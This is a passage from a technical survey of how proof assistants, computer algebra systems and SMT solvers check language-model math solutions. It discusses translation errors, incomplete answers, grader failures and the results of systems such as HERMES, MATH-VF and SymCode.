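| Checks per problem | 5.5 | 10.4 |

With a sample this small, the true rates of faithful translation could easily be eight to ten points higher or lower.

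Even when 80% of single steps are translated faithfully, most problems can have at least one bad translation. If a problem needs ten checks and translation errors are independent, the chance that all ten translations are faithful is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. For MATH-500, with a rate of 86% and 5.5 checks per problem, the chance is about 44%. These figures estimate how often every check tested the step that the generator actually wrote. They don't limit HERMES's accuracy, because a solution can still reach the right answer after a bad translation.

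The 11% figure depends heavily on the assumption that translation errors are independent. The chance would be 80% if the translator got either every step of a problem right or every step wrong, and zero if every problem had exactly two bad translations. Some clustering seems likely, because certain topics are hard to express in Lean and because the memory can carry a mistranslated step into later checks.

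Mistranslations are a bigger problem if they are more common on wrong steps, which a checker most needs to translate faithfully. Cornish and colleagues found this pattern when they deliberately broke valid steps and had eight models translate both versions. All four models fine-tuned for translation often turned broken steps into provable statements, and the ones that best preserved valid steps made this error most often. General-purpose models made it much less often.

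In one example, a broken step led to the equation 3ˣ = 5, and the translator Kimina declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies the equation, so the statement was vacuous and the false conclusion became provable. In the unbroken version, Kimina correctly declared x to be a real number. HERMES uses a translator from the Goedel family, which was also among the fine-tuned translators tested here. Its rate on wrong steps could therefore be much lower than its 80% average.

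### What valid steps can leave out

A solution can be wrong even if every step is valid and every translation is faithful.

Checking each step on its own can miss an omitted case. Suppose a model solves x² = 2x by writing "If x is not zero, dividing by x gives x = 2", and then gives 2 as the only answer. The step becomes a theorem with the hypotheses x² = 2x and x ≠ 0 and the conclusion x = 2. This theorem is true, so the step passes the check, but no step covers the case x = 0, which is also a solution.

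A solution can also ignore a condition in the problem. For the positive roots of x² − 4 = 0, it might correctly factor the equation and derive that x is 2 or −2, then give both as the answer. Each step would pass its check because none of them mentions that x must be positive.

A solution can also answer the wrong question. In the herd problem, it could prove that there are 124 camels and then give 124 as the number of dromedaries.

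A misreading of the problem can also pass, because it may become one of the theorem's hypotheses. If a solution to the shirt problem used 60% of the original price for "60% off", its answer would be $24. The theorem "if 14.40 is 0.6 times the original price, then the original price is 24" is true.

A false hypothesis can make later steps too easy to prove. Suppose the herd solution wrongly gives 134 camels, and the translator includes that among the hypotheses for the next step: 180 heads, 304 humps and 134 camels. These contradict each other, so any conclusion follows from them. A checker should therefore treat every step after the first false one as unverified, even if Lean accepts it.

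The same thing can happen by accident in a correct solution. One of Ospanov and colleagues' examples uses the fact that 24ⁿ ends in 6 when n is even. The Lean version assumes this for every even natural number, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 24⁰ is 1. The hypothesis is false, so this theorem is vacuous too.

One more theorem, which derives the complete answer from the original problem's conditions, can close most of these gaps. For x² = 2x, it would have to state that x solves the equation if and only if x = 2, which is false because x = 0 is also a solution. Stating this theorem requires a faithful translation of the whole problem, which the step-by-step design was partly meant to avoid.

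HERMES's generator sometimes submitted such a theorem as if it were a single step. One problem asks for the sum of all positive integers n such that n + 2 divides 3(n + 3)(n² + 9). The generator submitted the claim that the integers are exactly 1, 11 and 37 and that their sum is 49. Proving this would show that no case had been missed, but it would check the answer, not the argument that led to it.

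### Why a failed step is ambiguous

When Lean rejects a step, the step may be wrong, the translation may be wrong, or the prover may be too weak to find a proof that exists.

Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *LeanTutor*, a prototype tutor for students learning to write proofs. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, translates a student's proof into Lean one step at a time. The system adds each translated step to the formal proof so far and compiles the result. If Lean reports only that parts of the theorem remain unproved, the system accepts the step and moves on. It treats any other error as the student's mistake and stops there, even though its own translation may have caused the error.

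The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and their spot checks suggested that it "was not a big issue", but their other results make that hard to rely on. They tested the translator on proofs about the natural numbers, such as a proof that a + b = b + a, and gave it a reference solution to each theorem. It faithfully translated 56.8% of the steps in correct proofs, but only 18.0% of those proofs from beginning to end. In 30.1% of the proofs with a mistake, it translated every step before the mistake and Lean then gave an error on the mistaken step.

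The tutor would not necessarily reject 82% of correct proofs. Patel and colleagues compared each translated step with a reference version, so a different but acceptable step could count as a failure. Their test of the complete tutor doesn't show how often it rejects correct proofs either, because it used only flawed proofs that the system had already translated successfully.

LeanTutor can reject a true step whose stated reason is wrong, which is one advantage over checks that give each step to a powerful prover. The researchers made their flawed proofs by deleting a step. In one, the student never applies the induction hypothesis and declares the two sides equal. The equation is true, so a prover could easily supply the missing reason and the step would pass. LeanTutor translates the student's stated reason, that both sides are already identical, and Lean rejects it.

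Newer models still produce many ambiguous failures. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write each step of a proof in both ordinary language and Lean, without seeing Lean's response. They then compiled the proof in Lean. If it failed, they used another model call to classify the fault as mathematical or not, with at most one attempt to repair a syntax error. They labelled the first wrong step and every step after it incorrect, and intended the labels as training data for a model that checks proofs written in ordinary language.

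To test the labels, Claude Opus 5 read 99 of the proofs without seeing them. It disputed only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct. Of the 47 labelled incorrect, it found an error in 27 and none in 20. A second audit looked at the step where each proof first failed:

| Reason given for the failure | Steps that Claude Opus 5 judged sound |
|---|---|
| Rewriting in the wrong direction | 28 of 30 |
| Misapplied theorem | 26 of 30 |
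| Other formalization problem | 26 of 30 |
| Misused automation | 23 of 30 |
| Unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 |
| Invalid inequality bound | 13 of 30 |

The first four reasons concern the Lean code, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed all proofs that had failed for those reasons. The last two are meant to cover mathematical errors, yet the auditor rated 43% of those steps sound. The auditor is a language model and may have missed some errors, but its ratings suggest that in this system Lean's acceptance of a step was much more informative than its rejection.

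The most likely cause of a failure also depends on how many times the system attempts the translation. In HERMES, translation problems caused more than 60% of the failed checks when the system made one attempt. With more attempts, their share fell to 10% or less, and most of the remaining failures were statements that the prover could neither prove nor refute. Ospanov and colleagues sorted 100 of these statements by topic, and geometry was the most common, with 30. They link this to Mathlib, which has more than 56,000 declarations in algebra but only about 5,800 in geometry. A correct geometry step may fail because the library lacks the facts needed to prove it.

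Trying to prove the negation, as HERMES does, resolves some of the ambiguity when the translation is faithful. But if the translator turns a correct step into a false statement, the prover may refute that statement, and the generator will be told to revise a correct step.

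## What can a computer algebra system check?

Many steps in a written solution are calculations, which a computer algebra system can check without a formal proof. An equation such as (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1 goes into SymPy almost exactly as it appears in the solution, so less can go wrong in translation than with a proof assistant. However, only some of these checks prove a result, and the rest just provide evidence for it.

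### Simplifying a difference

The usual way to test whether two expressions are equal is to subtract one from the other and simplify:

```python
from sympy import simplify, symbols
x = symbols('x')

(x + 1)**2 == x**2 + 2*x + 1              # False: the forms differ
simplify((x + 1)**2 - (x**2 + 2*x + 1))   # 0
simplify((x + 1)**2 - (x**2 - 2*x + 1))   # 4*x
```

The first line is a common mistake, because `==` compares only the form of the two expressions. In the second line, the difference simplifies to 0, which proves the equation if SymPy's rules and code are correct. In the third, the difference simplifies to 4x, which isn't zero at x = 1, so the equation is false. A more complicated difference could equal zero even if SymPy can't simplify it to 0.

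Some equality tests can also be inconclusive. SymPy's `equals` method returns `None` if it can't determine whether two expressions are equal, according to *Development Tips*, a page on the SymPy project's wiki. Mathematica leaves the equation unevaluated in that case, according to Wolfram's documentation.

No simplifier can settle every case, because no algorithm can always decide whether an expression is zero for every x. Daniel Richardson proved this in 1968, even for expressions built only from x, rational numbers, π and ln 2 using addition, subtraction, multiplication, and nested sines, exponentials and absolute values.

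A later version of the proof uses the fact that sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is an integer. Sines can therefore encode whether a polynomial equation in several unknowns has an integer solution, which no algorithm can decide for every polynomial. The encoding produces an expression g that falls below 1 somewhere if and only if the equation has an integer solution. The absolute value turns this into a question of whether an expression equals zero, because |g − 1| − (g − 1) is zero everywhere exactly when g never falls below 1.

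Narrower classes of expressions can have complete tests; for polynomials with rational coefficients, a program can expand both sides and compare the coefficients. But algebra systems also fail on identities that people know how to prove. In *ASyMOB*, Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025) made problems harder by inserting expressions equal to 1, such as sinh(ln(Ax + √(A²x² + 1)))/(Ax). SymPy failed to recognize that two of the five hard types of these expressions equal 1.

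### Comparing values at sample points

When simplification can't settle whether two expressions are equal, a program can substitute numbers into both and compare the results. Shalyt and colleagues use both simplification and substitution to grade answers to ASyMOB, their benchmark of 35,368 problems on topics such as integrals, limits and differential equations. The numerical test uses five sets of random values for the variables and requires the two results to differ by less than 0.002% each time. Two correct antiderivatives can differ by a constant, so for indefinite integrals the test requires only that the difference be the same all five times.

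If the two sides of an equation differ at a chosen value, the equation is false, unless rounding caused the difference or the value lies outside the problem's domain. Agreement is usually only evidence that the equation is true. With a tolerance of 0.002%, 100,001 would match 100,000. Polynomials are an exception, because two polynomials in x of degree at most d must be equal if they agree at d + 1 values of x when computed without rounding. Otherwise their difference would be a non-zero polynomial with more roots than its degree allows.

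The choice of points also matters. The equation √(x²) = x passes at every positive x, but at x = −3 the left side is 3. A program that samples only positive numbers will never find the error. Simplification has the same weakness if the program declares x positive:

```python
from sympy import sqrt, symbols

x = symbols('x', real=True)
p = symbols('p', positive=True)
sqrt(x**2)    # Abs(x)
sqrt(p**2)    # p
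```

Including negative numbers in the sample can cause false rejections. If x is a length, √(x²) = x is correct, but a test at x = −3 would reject it. The program therefore needs to be given the problem's assumptions about x.

### Checking roots, integrals and sums

A program checks a claimed root by substituting it into the equation. If the arithmetic is exact, the check proves whether the value is a root.

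Integrals are often easier to check than to compute, because differentiation is more mechanical than integration. One ASyMOB problem asks for the integral of eˣ(x − 1)/(x(x + eˣ)) from 1 to 2. If a solution gives the antiderivative ln((x + eˣ)/x), SymPy can differentiate it and compare the result with the original function. The antiderivative is continuous between 1 and 2, so subtracting its value at 1 from its value at 2 gives the answer, ln((2 + e²)/(2 + 2e)), or about 0.2331. If the solution gives only the answer, SymPy can recompute the integral numerically, but agreement is only evidence that the answer is correct, not proof.

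The continuity condition is easy to forget. The integral of 1/x² from −1 to 1 is infinite, but subtracting the endpoint values of −1/x, whose derivative is 1/x², gives −2. That can't be right, because 1/x² is never negative.

Testing a formula for a sum at a few values of n also gives only evidence that it is correct. Suppose a solution includes the claim that 1² + 2² + … + n² equals F(n) = n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6. SymPy can check that F(0) = 0 and that F(n) − F(n − 1) simplifies to n², which proves the formula by induction.

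| Check | If it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simplify the difference to 0 | Proof, under the declared assumptions | Inconclusive, unless the leftover is clearly non-zero |
| Compare values at sample points | Evidence | Refutation, if the point is allowed and rounding isn't the cause |
| Substitute a root exactly | Proof that this value is a root | Refutation |
| Differentiate an antiderivative and simplify | Proof, where both functions are defined | Inconclusive, unless the leftover is clearly non-zero |
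| Recompute an integral numerically | Evidence | Strong evidence of an error |

### Correct answers and complete answers

As in the earlier example of x² = 2x, dividing x³ = 4x by x loses the root x = 0. The remaining answers, 2 and −2, both pass the substitution check. An equality test on the division also misses the error, because SymPy automatically reduces x³/x to x² and random sampling is very unlikely to pick x = 0.

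*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) uses this kind of error to distinguish correctness from completeness. A list of answers is correct if every value on it satisfies the condition, and complete if every value that satisfies the condition is on it. Substitution can establish only correctness, because it tests only the values on the list. In one test, an agent gave only a = 2 for a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2, and its answer passed the substitution check.

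A program can check that an answer is complete by solving the original equation and comparing the solutions with the answer. For x³ = 4x, `solveset` returns {−2, 0, 2}, so the comparison reveals the missing root. Testing more sample values is a weaker remedy. Yin also tried checking answers at sampled values, and in a 20-problem run this wrongly accepted three answers, each time because the sample missed the value or gap that mattered.

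### Matching an answer with the answer key

When an answer key exists, the algebra system only has to check whether two answers are equivalent. Many errors in this comparison come from misreading the notation. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that a rule-based checker can reject over small differences in notation, such as +∞ instead of ∞ in an interval.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on common training problems. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected 14% of right answers on average. This rate reached 22% on the hardest dataset and tended to rise with the ability of the model generating the answers, because stronger models solved problems with more complicated answers.

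Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, studied harder answers, such as matrices and piecewise functions. They found that math-verify, a SymPy-based checker from Hugging Face, failed to match −4in with the answer key's version of the same expression, which put n before i and set i in upright type. It also rejected an infinite product because the key used n for the index and the model used m.

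The researchers then collected answers on which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed. People labelled these answers, and 168 remained after the researchers removed those on which the labellers differed or were unsure. O3 judged 94% of them correctly and math-verify 6%. These aren't general accuracy rates, because the set excludes every answer on which the two agreed. The study's precision and recall figures imply that math-verify wrongly accepted 88 answers and wrongly rejected 70, so complicated notation can also cause false acceptances. These counts don't show which error is more common in general, because the researchers deliberately sampled equal numbers of each kind of disagreement.

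A simple compromise is to accept every answer the rule-based checker accepts and have a model check the ones it rejects. When Huang and colleagues did this, the share of correct answers that were accepted rose by about three percentage points, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were still correct.

### Checking equations as the model writes them

SymPy can also check the working, including while the model is still writing. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, describe a system that does this without a second language model:

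1. A program scans the text for newly completed equations. It splits a chain such as a = b = c into a = b and b = c.
2. It skips equations that look like definitions, and those whose two sides contain different variables. An equation such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0 is probably a condition to solve, so it shouldn't hold for every x.
3. SymPy compares the two sides at sampled values while the model continues writing. The equation holds, fails, can't be evaluated or takes too long.
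4. Only a failure interrupts the model. The program deletes everything after the faulty line and adds a note in the model's own voice, which gives the two unequal values and promises to redo the step. It does this at most three times per problem.

By contrast, MATH-VF, a 2025 system that calls both SymPy and Z3, waits for a complete solution before checking its statements.

Elimelech and colleagues tested three small open models on 2,700 easy and intermediate ASyMOB problems, with five attempts at each:

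| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

The models wrote only 6–7% more tokens with the checks. Almost all the improvement came from answers with a failed equation, where accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points. For the largest model, most of the gain was on problems it solved in some attempts and missed in others, because the checks can catch a slip but can't supply a method the model lacks.

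Many of the interrupted answers may not have needed help. For any of the three models, the checks flagged at most 72% of the wrong answers produced without interruption. For Qwen3-30B, those flagged wrong answers would make up at most 27% of all answers, but the checks flagged at least 53% of all answers. So roughly half or more of its flagged answers were right in the end. The model may have corrected its own slip in some of these, and others were probably false alarms. SymPy checks each equation separately from the problem, so it can reject one that holds only under the problem's assumptions. Like a step-by-step check in Lean, it also misses misread problems and omitted cases.

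The experiment also doesn't show whether the improvement came from knowing which line was wrong or from being prompted to stop and reconsider. A comparison with interruptions at random lines would help to distinguish the two.

### An agent that did worse with checks

Yin's results suggest that checks do not always improve accuracy. In Yin's agent, a DeepSeek model split each problem into parts and solved them, SymPy checked the results, and the model combined them into an answer. In three runs on the same 20 problems, the agent got 16, 15 and 13 right. The plain model got all 20 right each time.

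Even this small test suggests that the agent made the results worse. If it were as good as the plain model, each problem on which they differed would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance that all of these problems favour the plain model would then be 1 in 16 for the first run, 1 in 32 for the second and 1 in 128 for the third. These chances can't be multiplied, because all three runs used the same problems.

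The test can't show whether SymPy checks would help on harder problems, because the plain model's perfect score left no room for improvement. It also doesn't show that the checks caused the errors. Yin attributes most of the variation to how the model split the problems. SymPy sometimes received the wrong subproblem or never received the final answer. Elimelech and colleagues' system avoids this risk by letting the model solve the problem in its own way, and their models had much more room to improve.

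### Letting the model use the algebra system

A model can also call the algebra system directly. In *SymCode* (Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal, 2025), models write each solution as a SymPy program, with their reasoning in comments and assertions that test the result. If the program crashes or an assertion fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.

With GPT-5-nano, a small 2025 model, this raised accuracy on 60 AIME problems to 65.0%, from 51.7% with the best method that reasoned in prose. On the easier MATH-500, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 91.4%. The researchers then removed parts of the system one after another and measured AIME accuracy each time:

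| Version | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 65.0% |
| Without retries | 61.7% |
| Also without assertions | 58.5% |
| Also with ordinary numerical Python instead of SymPy | 48.3% |

The assertions accounted for about two problems and SymPy for about six, so most of the benefit seems to have come from calculating exactly rather than from checking. The model that writes the solution also writes the assertions, so if it misreads the problem, both can contain the same mistake. Misreadings made up 56% of SymCode's errors on AIME.

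Snopov and Magai (2026), in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, tested newer models on harder problems. They gave 15 systems 133 problems drawn from research papers, with and without SageMath. Every system scored higher with SageMath, by 9.7 percentage points on average. Qwen 3.7-Max gained the most, rising from 42.1% to 69.9%. GPT-5.5 had the best final score, 75.2%, up from 67.7%, a gain of ten problems.

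The gains may not all come from SageMath. The agents could also look up documentation and take up to 15 tool calls, and they used between 4.5 and 99 times as many tokens. Small differences between systems may also not be real, because about a third of the answers counted as correct were accepted only by a panel of three language models. SymPy accepted 39.2% of all the answers, and the panel then accepted another 747 that SymPy had rejected.

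The strongest models typically finished within three or four rounds of tool use, and Snopov and Magai suggest that these models mainly used SageMath to check answers they had already reached. But a model can also use it to guess a formula from examples. One problem was to find a property of a family of knots with a parameter p. GPT-5.5 computed the cases p = 2 to 6, found the value p − 1 each time, and conjectured that this held for every p. The calculations are good evidence for the formula but don't prove it.

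### Certificates that a proof assistant can check

Algebra systems can also return wrong results. Shalyt and colleagues report that WolframAlpha gave the wrong limit for A(2 tan(Bx/2)/(Bx))^(3C/(Bx)²) as x approaches 0. The correct limit is A·e^(C/4), so a checker that relied on WolframAlpha's answer would reject a correct solution.

One remedy is to have the algebra system produce a certificate, a piece of mathematics that is hard to find but easy to check, and pass it to a proof assistant. For x³ = 4x, the certificate is the factorization x³ − 4x = x(x − 2)(x + 2). Lean can use it to prove that no root is missing:

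```lean
import Mathlib

theorem all_roots (x : ℝ) :
    x ^ 3 = 4 * x ↔ x = 0 ∨ x = 2 ∨ x = -2 := by
  constructor
  · intro h
    have factored : x * ((x - 2) * (x + 2)) = 0 := by
      linear_combination h
    rcases mul_eq_zero.mp factored with h0 | h1
    · exact Or.inl h0
    · rcases mul_eq_zero.mp h1 with h2 | h3
      · exact Or.inr (Or.inl (by linarith))
      · exact Or.inr (Or.inr (by linarith))
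  · rintro (rfl | rfl | rfl) <;> norm_num
```

The symbol ∨ means "or". The line beginning `have factored` contains the certificate, and `linear_combination` checks it by expanding the product. The rest of the first half uses the fact that a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. If the algebra system had found the wrong factors, the check would fail, so a bug in the algebra system can waste time but, like a faulty tactic, can't cause a false acceptance. Mathlib's `polyrith` tactic worked the same way, with SageMath searching for the coefficients of an algebraic identity and Lean checking the identity.

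Sums of squares do the same job for inequalities. To show that x² + xy + y² is never negative, an algebra system can rewrite it as (x + y/2)² + (3/4)y²:

```lean
example (x y : ℝ) : 0 ≤ x ^ 2 + x * y + y ^ 2 := by
  have certificate : x ^ 2 + x * y + y ^ 2
      = (x + y / 2) ^ 2 + 3 / 4 * y ^ 2 := by ring
  rw [certificate]
  positivity
```

Here `ring` checks that the two expressions are equal, and `positivity` uses the fact that squares can't be negative. Programs often search for sums of squares with approximate arithmetic, so they have to convert the coefficients to exact fractions before Lean can check the sum.

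A true inequality may not have a certificate of this simple form. The polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is never negative, but Theodore Motzkin showed in 1967 that it isn't a sum of squares of polynomials. Multiplying it by (x² + y²)² does give a sum of squares, which proves the inequality everywhere except at x = y = 0. At that point the polynomial equals 1, so the inequality holds there too.

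## What can an SMT solver check?

An algebra system checks calculations, but many steps in a solution are inferences, in which one fact is supposed to follow from others. An SMT solver can test an inference without anyone writing a proof, and can often return a counterexample when the inference fails.

### Checking a step by refutation

A program tests a step by giving the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. "Unsatisfiable" means the step follows, "satisfiable" means there is a counterexample, and "unknown" means the solver could not decide whether the step follows.

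Suppose a solution goes from ab = ac to b = c, where all three are real numbers:

```
(declare-const a Real)
(declare-const b Real)
(declare-const c Real)
(assert (= (* a b) (* a c)))   ; premise
(assert (not (= b c)))         ; negated conclusion
(check-sat)                    ; sat
(get-model)                    ; for example a = 0, b = 1, c = 2
```

Every counterexample has a = 0, because a(b − c) = 0 and b − c isn't zero. The solution divided by a without ruling out a = 0. Adding the line `(assert (not (= a 0.0)))` changes the result to "unsat", so the step is valid when a isn't zero.

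The new premise must be given in the problem or proved in the solution. If neither establishes that a is non-zero, the solution must deal with a = 0 as a separate case. A system that lets a model add any premise that makes the check pass will accept bad steps.

The premises also have to be consistent. For this reason, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, count a claim as proved only if the premises are satisfiable by themselves. They also test the premises with the claim itself, which separates a false claim from one that merely doesn't follow:

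| Premises | Claim | Premises and negated claim | Premises and claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab = ac, a ≠ 0 | b = c | unsat | sat | Follows |
| ab = ac, a ≠ 0 | b = c + 1 | sat | unsat | Contradicted |
| ab = ac | b = c | sat | sat | Possible, but doesn't follow |
| ab = ac, a ≠ 0, b > c | Any claim | unsat | unsat | The premises are contradictory |

A timeout or a syntax error also leaves the claim unresolved.

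### Which steps can a solver decide?

A class of formulas is decidable if some algorithm finishes with the right answer for every formula in the class. Even on a decidable class, a real solver can run out of time or memory.

| Kind of formula | Is it decidable? | Typical steps |
|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic, over real or whole numbers | Yes | Most school word problems, such as the herd of camels |
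| Polynomials over the real numbers | Yes, but the worst cases are extremely slow | School algebra, coordinate geometry, many olympiad inequalities |
| Polynomials over whole numbers | No | Olympiad number theory |
| "For all" and "there exists" combined with unknown functions | No | Functional equations, sequences, most research mathematics |

In linear arithmetic, unknowns can be added together and multiplied by fixed numbers, but not by each other. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that linear arithmetic over the whole numbers is decidable, even with quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists").

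Alfred Tarski proved the corresponding result for polynomials over the real numbers. With one unknown, the polynomial x² − 4 can change sign only at −2 and 2, which split the number line into five pieces: the two points, the interval between them and the two outer intervals. Testing one value from each piece settles any question about the polynomial's sign. With more unknowns, the pieces become regions of a higher-dimensional space, and their number can grow doubly exponentially. If the work for n unknowns grows like 2^(2ⁿ), three unknowns require 256 units of work and five require more than four billion. An olympiad geometry problem with ten points can have up to 20 coordinates, so in practice a solver may never finish it, even though the problem is decidable.

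No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which also limits simplifiers in algebra systems. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. A solver can still settle many individual equations, and a good written solution can make them easier to settle. In the earlier problem, the task was to find every positive integer n for which n + 2 divides 3(n + 3)(n² + 9). If a solver is given only the final claim that n must be 1, 11 or 37, there are infinitely many candidates to check. But dividing the polynomial by n + 2 leaves a remainder of 39, so n + 2 must divide 39 and only values of n up to 37 need checking.

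Quantifiers cause a different difficulty. To use a premise that holds for all x and y, the solver has to pick particular values to substitute. Suppose f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y, and the claim is that f(0) = 0. Substituting x = y = 0 gives f(0) = 2f(0), so f(0) = 0. If the solver doesn't find a useful substitution, it may return "unknown" or keep searching until it runs out of time.

Proving a claim about every whole number n often requires induction, which Z3 doesn't attempt by itself. But if the solution supplies the induction, Z3 can check its parts. In the earlier induction for the sum of the first n squares, the main step is an equation between polynomials that holds for every real n, so Z3 can treat n as a real number, which keeps the problem in a decidable class.

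Research proofs contain steps like this too, such as an inequality between a few constants. But most steps involve objects like groups, manifolds or function spaces, which an SMT solver can represent only through long lists of quantified axioms. Proof assistants are much better suited to these steps.

### MATH-VF: two tools and a critic

A system can check more kinds of steps by combining an SMT solver with an algebra system. MATH-VF, presented in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025), does this and uses the language model DeepSeek-V3 in two roles.

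The model, acting as the "formalizer", rewrites the problem and its solution in SimpleMath, a notation close to ordinary mathematical writing. It labels each statement as a fact, an assumption, a definition, a theorem or a conclusion, and records which earlier statements each conclusion uses as premises. A conclusion and its premises form a judgement. Almost every conclusion needs at most four premises, so for a solution with 20 statements the system has to read at most about 80 statements, compared with 210 if it reread everything up to each step.

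The model acts as a "critic" and decides whether each conclusion follows from its premises. It can reason in words, use SymPy for calculations and use Z3 for logical questions. Unlike a proof assistant, it accepts gaps between the premises and the conclusion.

Zhou and Zhang give one example in full. The premise is f(x) = 3ˣx² − 3ˣy − 3ˣ + x² − y − 1, and the conclusion to check is that x² < y whenever f(x) < 0. The critic requests a factorization and receives (3ˣ + 1)(x² − y + 1). Since 3ˣ + 1 is always positive, f(x) is negative exactly when the other factor is. The critic then uses Z3 to check whether x² − y + 1 < 0 and x² ≥ y can both hold. Z3 returns "unsat", and the critic accepts the conclusion.

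This division of work is sensible because the critic first removes exponentials such as 3ˣ, for which Z3 has no complete method. But the factorization is wrong, since the second factor should be x² − y − 1. The conclusion is also false, because at x = 0 and y = 0, f(x) is −2 but x² is not less than y. The mistake may be a misprint, but as printed, the example is a false acceptance in which Z3 gives the correct answer for the wrong formula. Such mistakes could also happen in practice, because the critic passes its requests to other language-model agents, which run the tools.

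The main test used solutions to the MATH-500 problems by four models from 2024. MATH-VF had to say whether each solution contained an error:

| Solution generator | Generator's accuracy | Critic without tools | MATH-VF |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 80.2% | 90.6% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.6% | 87.9% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.3% | 89.3% | 94.3% |

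A verifier that accepted every solution would score about the same as the generator's accuracy. On DeepSeek-V3's solutions, the critic without tools did no better than that baseline, while MATH-VF scored about six points above it.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tools, because the critic without tools also read the original solution instead of the SimpleMath version. Zhou and Zhang report no experiment that removes only SymPy, only Z3 or only the translation.

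They also tried translating the solutions into Rocq, but fewer than 10% of the correct ones passed, because the models of 2024 wrote Rocq badly without special training.

Two more tests used MATH-VF to improve the generator's answers. In one, it chose among eight solutions to each problem, taking the shortest one in which it found no error. In the other, it sent its criticisms back to the generator for another attempt. The table gives the resulting accuracy:

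| Solution generator | Majority vote of eight | MATH-VF chooses from eight | Generator criticizes itself | MATH-VF criticizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 83.1% | 83.6% | 80.9% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.9% | 90.5% | 90.1% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.1% | 86.4% | 83.7% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.7% | 88.7% | 80.1% | 82.6% |

When used to choose solutions, MATH-VF clearly beat the majority vote only with Qwen2.5-14B, by five points. Most of that gain didn't depend on the tools, because the critic reached 87.6% without them. The criticism helped more consistently, by 2.3 to 2.6 points. Some of the benefit with the Qwen models may come from having DeepSeek-V3 as the critic, but that can't explain the gain when DeepSeek-V3 also generated the solutions.

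ProcessBench tests whether a system can find the first wrong step in a solution. MATH-VF's average F1 score, which combines performance on solutions with and without errors, was 74.1, compared with 78.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a reward model trained for the task. MATH-VF scored much lower than the reward model on grade-school problems (77.2 to 87.3) but slightly higher on one of the two olympiad-level sets (76.1 to 74.3). Zhou and Zhang suggest that it handles hard problems better because it breaks every solution into small inferences, which don't necessarily get harder as the problem does.

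Unlike MATH-VF, the system described in *LogicTrack* (2026) translates each step for a solver as soon as the model writes it, so later steps can build on verified ones.

### Premises that nobody wrote down

Many correct steps depend on facts that a human reader supplies without noticing. Like SymPy, a solver can reject a correct step if it isn't given these facts. For example, if w is the width of a square and the solver is given w² = 9 but not w > 0, it rejects the step to w = 3 with the counterexample w = −3.

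Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, describe this problem in a system that checks models' reasoning one sentence at a time. GPT-5 identifies each sentence's premises and translates them for Z3, while a separate tool looks up factual claims on the web. The researchers note that any small logical leap or unstated assumption makes the Z3 check fail. (Their program reports this failure as "unsatisfiable", the reverse of the convention in a refutation check.)

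The system was tested on 13 long reasoning traces, in which people had labelled 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, it found 80% of the wrong sentences in a trace, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. When GPT-5 judged the sentences just by reading them, it found 66% of the wrong ones, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were wrong.

These figures cover the whole system, so they don't show how many false alarms came from missing premises, and some of the traces weren't mathematical. About 44% of the false alarms arose because the system had wrongly flagged an earlier step and then flagged later ones that depended on it. Chen and colleagues tolerate false alarms because a person reviews every flag. The same error rate would be a serious problem in a system that automatically discards flagged solutions.

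### Translations that change with the wording

Two 2023 systems for logical reasoning, Logic-LM and LINC, began the practice of having a language model translate a question for a solver to answer. Much of the evidence about how these translations fail still comes from logic puzzles rather than mathematics.

In one common failure, the model gives the same thing two names. If a puzzle mentions "a student" in one sentence and "the pupil" in another, the model may create two unrelated symbols, and the solver can't connect the sentences. *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by rewording existing puzzles without changing their logic. GPT-4's accuracy on one set, ProntoQA, fell from 90.5% to 46.4%. Having GPT-4 keep a table of which expressions meant the same thing raised its accuracy on the reworded puzzles to 87.1%.

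GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the study used logic tools other than SMT solvers, but the mechanism would be the same with Z3. If the dromedaries became "the one-humped animals" halfway through a solution to the herd problem and the translator created a new variable for them, Z3 would find a counterexample to a correct step. Word problems are probably more prone to this error than algebra, because a quantity named d in mathematical notation usually keeps that name throughout.

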